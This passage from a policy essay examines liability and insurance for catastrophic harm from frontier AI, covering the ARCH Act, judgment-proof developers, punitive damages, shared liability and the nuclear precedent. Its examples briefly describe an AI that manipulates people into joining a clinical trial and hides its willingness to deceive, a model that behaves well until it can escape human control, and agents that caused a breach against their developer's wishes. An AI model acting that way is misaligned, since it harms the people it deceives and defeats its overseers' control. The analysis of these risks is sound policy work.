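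Under joint liability, victims can collect the full amount from any developer in the chain. That developer must then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, an American developer improves it, and the result causes $3 billion in damage for which they are equally responsible. The victims could collect everything from the American company, which might never recover $1.5 billion from the Chinese one. This protects victims when they cannot collect from one of the defendants, but it may make American developers wary of building on foreign models. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues instead for the approach of nuclear law, which makes a single party liable, because it reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure.

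Exempting deployers from liability prevents developers from using contracts to pass the cost to customers who can't inspect the model. But the exemption goes too far when the customer caused the harm. If a utility ignored its developer's warnings and gave an agent control of a power grid, the developer would owe the victims all of their damages under the Act. Victims could still sue the utility for negligence, but the Act lets a developer seek contribution only from other developers. Porcaro would make both the company hosting a model and its user liable, so the user would still have a reason to be careful.

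#### Problems in the drafting

The bill defines a frontier model partly by its ability to cause a catastrophe. After a disaster this may be easy to show, since proof that the model caused the harm also proves that it could, though a developer could argue that its model contributed to the harm but could not have caused it alone. Before a disaster, a developer can't be sure which of its models the law covers, and an attorney general seeking a court order might have to prove the capability with evidence that the developer holds.

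The rules on published weights and exemptions use the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. The numbering of the definitions skips from three to five, so one may have been lost during editing. The sentence meant to exclude single-task tools provides that they are not "high-capability" models, but liability depends on whether something is a "frontier" model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the bill covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but the bill itself applies that threshold to the developer. A company that had once trained a model above the threshold could therefore be liable for a much smaller one, while a company that had never done so would be exempt even if its model was more dangerous.

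The summary also describes frontier development as ultrahazardous "only when" it causes catastrophic harm, but the bill contains no such condition. It declares the activity abnormally dangerous under the state's common law and preserves all common-law claims, so the victim of a single injury could argue that the declaration entitles him to strict liability too. A legislature that wants the rule only for catastrophes should state that the declaration has no effect on smaller claims.

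#### Progress in the states

No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act by 4 December 2026, and the institute's page lists no sponsor. The closest bill is New Jersey's A5607, introduced on 5 October, which would apply strict product liability to chatbots that injure their users. By 10 November it was before the Assembly's appropriations committee and neither house had passed it, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). The institute's separate model bill on product liability lists a chatbot that leads a child to suicide among the harms that developers control (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

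Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, used similar thresholds for nearly the opposite purpose, to shield companies from liability. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that Anthropic, which wanted changes to the bill, objected to giving companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

### Useful releases that a company would cancel

A company often collects only part of the benefit of its product. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits, of which its developer would collect $200 million, but would also cause $300 million in expected harm. Releasing it would make society $700 million better off, but a developer strictly liable for the harm would expect to lose $100 million and cancel the release. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could hinder innovation.

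Weil answers that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A grant of just over $100 million would be enough for the release in the example to go ahead. Excusing developers from liability for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it is worth most to the company with the most dangerous model. Weil is right about this, but the solution needs officials who can identify useful models and a legislature willing to pay for them. A state that adopted strict liability without any grants would probably lose some worthwhile releases.

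The loss is most likely with published weights, because a developer that gives a model away earns little from it directly, even though universities and small firms may benefit greatly. The bill reduces this problem somewhat by limiting liability for published weights to five years and to foreseeable harm. These limits may even make the rule milder than the one for closed models, whose developers would be liable for all catastrophic harm with no cutoff date. However, the bill doesn't make clear whether the rule for published weights replaces the general rule or adds to it.

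Nobody can recall published weights, which is also a good reason to make developers think harder before publishing them. However, liability can't cover every consequence. In Weil's example, a Chinese laboratory learns from an open Meta model, and this pushes OpenAI to rush to release something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that, and Weil accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

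### No credit for care

Under strict liability, a developer owes the same damages for an accident no matter how careful it was. This seems unfair to careful developers, but the alternative is to leave the loss with victims, who had even less control over the risk. Precautions still benefit the developer by making accidents less likely. For example, a safeguard that reduces the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1% saves the developer $10 million in expected damages.

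Some proposals let developers qualify in advance for relief from strict liability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability by default for advanced AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, with safe harbours that return a developer to ordinary fault-based rules. One safe harbour covers models below a certain amount of computation. This rewards developers for building smaller models, which is useful but different from rewarding them for being careful.

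Under the ARCH Act, a developer's level of care would not matter even when a court divides damages among several developers. The court would consider how much each developer contributed to the model's abilities and deployment, and how closely its actions were connected to the harm. Also considering the quality of each developer's safeguards would reward careful companies without reducing victims' compensation.

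### Clear duties as an alternative

Some people who work on AI safety think the choice between negligence and strict liability gets too much attention. They would rather turn good safety practices into specific legal duties, such as testing a model before release or isolating it during hacking tests. Courts already settle technical disputes with expert witnesses. If the main problem is that developers hold the evidence, a legislature could require them to disclose it or make them prove they were careful.

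International airlines are subject to a mixture of strict liability and negligence. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's injuries up to a limit, currently about $200,000. Above that limit, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent. A similar rule for AI would guarantee victims some compensation and reward careful developers, but it would weaken the incentive to limit risky activity where the potential harm is largest.

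Clear duties are also easier to pass into law. Even after the breaches of 2026, Hawley and Murphy's bill still makes a developer's liability depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main form of tort liability for frontier AI, but considers tort law inadequate overall and in some respects "actively perverse". He is especially concerned that society relies on developers to discover the risks, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate those risks before any harm occurs.

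A legislature can adopt both strict liability and specific duties, and the ARCH Act would leave negligence claims and state regulation in place. If the legislature has time for only one, specific duties are the better choice for dangers that people already understand, because inspectors can enforce them before anyone is hurt. Strict liability adds most when a new model fails in a way that regulators did not anticipate, provided the developer can still pay damages.

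## Harm larger than a company can pay for

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it could pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If a $3 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would gain $7 billion from it, but a developer that cares only about money wouldn't buy it.

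Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Shavell showed in 1986 that such a defendant takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. The victims also aren't fully compensated. In the example, they would collect at most ten cents for each dollar they lost.

Shavell found that the problem starts at smaller harms under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a $700 million safeguard would halve the risk to 0.5%, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer $500 million in expected damages, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard saves the full $1 billion and is worth buying. Strict liability therefore loses some of its advantage for the largest harms.

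A catastrophe can easily cause more harm than a company can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A very rich company might have been able to pay for the hurricane damage, but no company could have paid for the pandemic.

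### Which developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that even the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of insurance in total, and asked which developers a bill of that size would bankrupt. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it without much trouble, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they might have had to raise the money from investors.

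Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion bill about ten times over. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the document the company filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In November it sold roughly 956 million shares at $83 each, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The sale raised about $79 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $211 billion.

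But $20 billion is what insurers can cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic's $211 billion would pay for about a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. Victims might not get all of it, because in a bankruptcy the company's cloud providers would be claiming the same money. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, puts Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel.

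The incentives look better once the share price is taken into account. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 1% chance of a disaster that wiped out this value would cost the owners $15 billion in expectation, so the $3 billion precaution would be well worth buying. The valuation would do little to compensate victims, however, because it rests on future profits that would vanish in the same disaster. It is also too low to give the owners enough incentive to prevent the worst disasters. With a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, society still expects to lose $10 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $1.5 billion.

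Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He puts more blame on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to copy safety research they did not pay for. He argues that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash at all times. That seems right for companies of that size, but inability to pay could still be decisive for a small developer with a dangerous model.

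### Limited liability and the sale of shares

Shareholders can lose what they invested, but people harmed by a company normally can't claim its shareholders' houses or savings. An October opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm companies do. Insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion. Nobody can pay the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the piece argues that Congress should have postponed Anthropic's share offering until it had created a system of licences, independent testing and compensation funds.

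Anthropic gave the critics much of their material. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its draft prospectus about "existential risks to humanity" and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company also told them that safety work takes a lot of resources and has unclear returns. These warnings may protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits, but they do not help bystanders.

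The Common Dreams article warns that spending commitments and quarterly reports to investors will make any pause harder, and that once pension funds hold Anthropic's shares, tens of millions of households will also have a stake in rapid development. That political pressure is plausible, but outside investors will have less power inside Anthropic than the article implies, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders also own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They would lose that wealth if a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, but they could also lose much of it if the company fell behind a rival.

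The offering helped potential victims in one narrow respect, since it left Anthropic with more money to pay them. A more direct remedy would be to weaken limited liability. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that when a company can't fully pay the people it has injured, its shareholders should pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. If a disaster left $800 billion unpaid, a pension fund with 0.1% of the shares would owe $800 million. Investors would then have good reason to ask about safety before buying shares. But savers who didn't know what the company was testing would pay much of the bill, and collecting from millions of shareholders in many countries would take years.

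The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a public offering but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous, as the Common Dreams article concedes. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year, so the new Congress could still attach conditions to its offering.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, a court could make it pay for the risk beforehand. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. In his example, a drug company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate those patients and also pay punitive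 damages, because a slightly more patient system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do much more harm.

The size of the award follows from simple arithmetic. Let $p_c$ be the chance of a catastrophe, $L$ the part of the loss that nobody could collect, and $p_a$ the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. For the developer to face the full expected cost, each accident must carry punitive damages of

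$$D = \frac{p_c \times L}{p_a}.$$

If a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the expected catastrophic loss is $10 billion. The award for each smaller accident is then $100 billion, because a 10% chance of paying that amount also comes to an expected $10 billion.

Weil's rule of thumb gives the same answer. He writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. The example has 100 near misses per catastrophe, so covering a $10 trillion harm requires a defendant that can pay $100 billion.

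#### Estimates and incentives

Weil accepts that courts would have to estimate the catastrophic risk, and wants safety researchers to develop methods for doing so. An award would be only as accurate as the estimate. If two experts relied largely on judgement, and one put the chance at 0.01% and the other at 1%, the award could be anything from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

A developer might also respond by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it trains its model to avoid minor, visible misbehaviour, which halves the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. At $100 billion per near miss, this saves the developer $5 billion in expected damages. A court could correct for this by doubling the award to $200 billion, but only if it knew that near misses had become rarer and why.

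#### What the Supreme Court allows

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million in injuries, a nine-to-one ratio would limit punitive damages to $90 million, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that the formula requires.

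Courts setting punitive damages may consider harm that could have happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme might have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of Weil's award would be for danger to such people. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of a risk, so a developer that was merely unlucky would not owe them there.

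A legislature could avoid some of these problems by having a regulator impose a fee or fine for the risk, but this approach would still require the estimate.

#### Warnings and ability to pay

Some catastrophes may give little warning. If there were only ten near misses for each one, the award in the example would rise to $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil admits that punitive damages would then be unlikely to work. An engineered pandemic might well have few near misses, since a terrorist may need only one success. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control might also give little warning.

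Even $100 billion is more than most developers have. Anthropic could pay it once or perhaps twice, but Mistral could not pay it. Insurance might not help, because California and New York, among other states, forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages. In the example, Weil's method is a great improvement because it lets the law deal with harms a hundred times larger than a company could pay for, but it still has a limit.

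#### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach fits Weil's description better than any other incident so far. OpenAI's agents did something the company did not want and caused limited damage, and a stronger group of agents might have caused much more. Suppose a court found that OpenAI's test had a 10% chance of leading to a breach and a 0.1% chance of causing $300 billion in damage. The formula would give an award of $3 billion, or less if OpenAI could have paid part of the $300 billion.

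Someone would have to sue for damages first, and Hugging Face has indicated that it won't. The court would also have to decide what those agents could have done in July. Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions in damage was about more capable agents six to twelve months later, so it is weak evidence of the risk OpenAI took that month. OpenAI's own test results and internal messages would be better evidence.

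### Making the other developers pay

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which the other frontier developers would cover whatever the responsible one could not pay. Similarly, when an American insurance company fails, a state guaranty association collects money from the surviving insurers to pay the failed company's customers' claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

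In the first example, the developer worth $100 billion had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and would not buy a $3 billion precaution. If its rivals had to pay the remaining $900 billion, their expected cost would be $9 billion, so they would gain by buying the precaution for the developer. A rival responsible for 40% of the $900 billion would have an expected cost of $3.6 billion, so it would gain even if it paid the full $3 billion itself.

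Developers would therefore have a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, accept outside audits and share tools for controlling models, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make this legal. Developers already share some of the consequences of a disaster. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That common interest did not prevent the breaches of 2026, but a $360 billion bill would be a stronger incentive.

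Monitoring a rival is difficult. OpenAI took about a week to find traces of the July breach in its own records, and no competitor could have found them sooner. Developers also guard their training methods most carefully from each other. They would probably need to hire independent inspectors who could see every developer's systems and report only the dangers.

Friedman's suggested measure of risk uses computing power, model size and revenue, which show how big a developer is but not how careful it is. Google could owe more than a reckless start-up even if Google's safeguards were far better, and improving them wouldn't reduce its share. Adding the results of outside audits to the formula would help correct this.

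A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has first. He recognizes that this could bankrupt a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. Alternatives include asking rivals to cover only the costs above a fixed sum, and treating their money as a loan that the responsible company must repay. These would keep the company in business but reduce the financial penalty for recklessness.

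The greatest drawback of making developers share losses is that one disaster could also bankrupt careful companies. Few developers could pay $360 billion for another developer's mistake. State laws usually prevent such a chain of failures among insurers by limiting what each must contribute in a year, often to 1% or 2% of its premiums. A similar limit for AI developers would protect the careful ones but leave most of a trillion-dollar loss unpaid.

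### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. A power company must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what further compensation is needed. The contributions from other operators resemble Friedman's plan, with a limit on each one.

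*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, an earlier paper by Trout, adapts this arrangement to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for critical incidents, including near misses that could easily have caused a catastrophe. Nobody else would be liable, and a cap would limit developers' total liability. The law would require them to buy insurance, and the government would cover losses too large for insurers.

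Trout argues that a legal cap on liability, set well above a company's assets and combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off, because bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them do less. If insurers can supply only $20 billion, as he later estimated, the developer or the government would have to cover the other $180 billion under a $200 billion cap.

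Weil rejects the cap for AI because he wants liability to prevent disasters as well as compensate victims. He argues that the law doesn't depend on fear of damages to make nuclear operators careful, because engineers and regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody yet knows how to do the same for a frontier model. He also thinks capped liability combined with strict regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power, whereas Trout calls the nuclear regime a success.

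The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Nuclear accidents have harmed few Americans, but power companies ordered hardly any new reactors after the late 1970s. No plant could operate without a federal licence, so the nuclear precedent supports using insurance alongside approval before release but provides little evidence that insurance could replace approval.

A government that provides a backstop also has to charge for it. If it covers $800 billion of a possible $1 trillion loss for free, a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing that loss receives cover worth $8 billion a year, while one with a 0.1% chance receives $800 million. Like an exemption from liability, this subsidy is largest for the most dangerous company. Trout proposes that the government charge premiums based on risk and spend the money on safety, much as a pollution tax can fund cleanup.

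### When insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance turns a remote chance of bankruptcy into a regular premium. If an insurer covered the $900 billion that the developer in the first example could not pay, a fair premium would be at least $9 billion. The developer would spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed this charge. But if it could buy only $20 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the premium would be about $200 million. The precaution would then save the developer $1.2 billion in premium and expected losses of its own, which is still less than the $3 billion it costs.

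So the insurance available today could not solve the problem through premiums alone. Trout argues for insurance more because of the other things insurers do. They can inspect customers, refuse to cover dangerous practices, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests cars to compare their safety.

The nuclear industry is a more forceful example. Its main liability insurer sends engineers to inspect plants. Another insurer, which the power companies own together, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with its own inspectors. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. AI developers have no comparable way to get a rival's reckless chief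 executive removed.

Insurance can also increase the risk of harm, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Insurers sometimes find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers supplied lawyers who helped customers hide damaging information after an attack. He identifies several conditions that make insurers more likely to reduce risk.

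| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | The insurer can afford to inspect each one closely | Met |
| Rare but enormous losses, with high limits on cover | The insurer can't afford to wait and learn from claims | The losses are possible, but nobody sells such cover |
| A specialist insurer with little competition, ideally owned by its customers | It keeps most of the benefit of its safety research | Not met |
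| Clear and strict liability | Legal manoeuvres save less money than preventing accidents | Not met |
| Dangers that experts have already identified | The insurer can build a model of how they might happen | Partly met |

Trout concludes that a law should require insurance only for catastrophes, encourage developers to set up a joint insurer, and bar any developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns. Requiring insurance against every kind of AI accident would do less good, because customers and competition already push developers to fix frequent, minor faults. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and could gain from such a law, although it did not fund the research.

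Some evidence from another industry suggests that requiring insurance reduces harm. A 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower found that small oil and gas companies in Texas did less environmental damage after the state made them insure against cleanup costs. But oil spills are common enough for insurers to learn from, whereas an insurer covering AI catastrophes would have to set its first premiums largely by judgement.

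### What insurers cover now

AI developers' ordinary business insurance was not designed for catastrophes. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. A model that helped shut down a power grid might therefore cause a loss that no policy covers.

Specialist cover exists on a much smaller scale. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October. That is 0.25% of the $20 billion in Trout's test. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover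 a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Businesses that use AI are also losing some of their liability insurance cover. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, has introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The forms took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Verisk is considering more exclusions for AI agents.

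The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so it is still unclear whether most policies cover harm from AI. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. If exclusions spread anyway, a patient injured by a clinic's AI agent might find that the clinic has no cover for the injury and cannot pay, and would then have more reason to sue the developer.

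Sacks has suggested that insurance could help enforce the White House accord. If a company's staff reported a safety problem and its leaders ignored it, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives might respond by discouraging staff from writing reports, as they might with criminal penalties, so an insurance policy should protect executives who act promptly on a report.

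### Losses that no payment can address

After human extinction, there would be nobody to sue or compensate. A collapse of society could have nearly the same effect, because the courts might stop working and an insurer's investments might be worthless. The threat of damages would not make a developer more careful about either outcome, since its owners would already have lost everything.

In 2024, Anthropic told California legislators that it preferred that the state hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes rather than enforce rules beforehand. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Weil objected that year that a penalty that comes after extinction can't deter a company from causing it.

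Trout hopes that reducing insurable catastrophes will also reduce the chance of extinction. This is reasonable where both would have the same cause. For example, better isolation during tests might stop both an agent that would damage a thousand companies and one that would do far worse. The argument is less reassuring for dangers that have no smaller version for insurers to study.

The government could instead charge developers for the risk of extinction in advance, as Trout suggests for other uninsurable losses. Jones's value of a life puts the loss of everyone alive at $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million yearly risk would call for a premium of $80 billion, more than twice Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. A one-in-a-billion risk would call for $80 million, which Anthropic could easily afford. No expert can reliably tell those two risks apart, so the charge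 would be ruinous or trivial depending on whose guess the government used. Weil, who generally prefers liability to regulation, writes that if warnings before a catastrophe are unlikely, governments may have to consider requiring approval before models are released, as they do for medicines.
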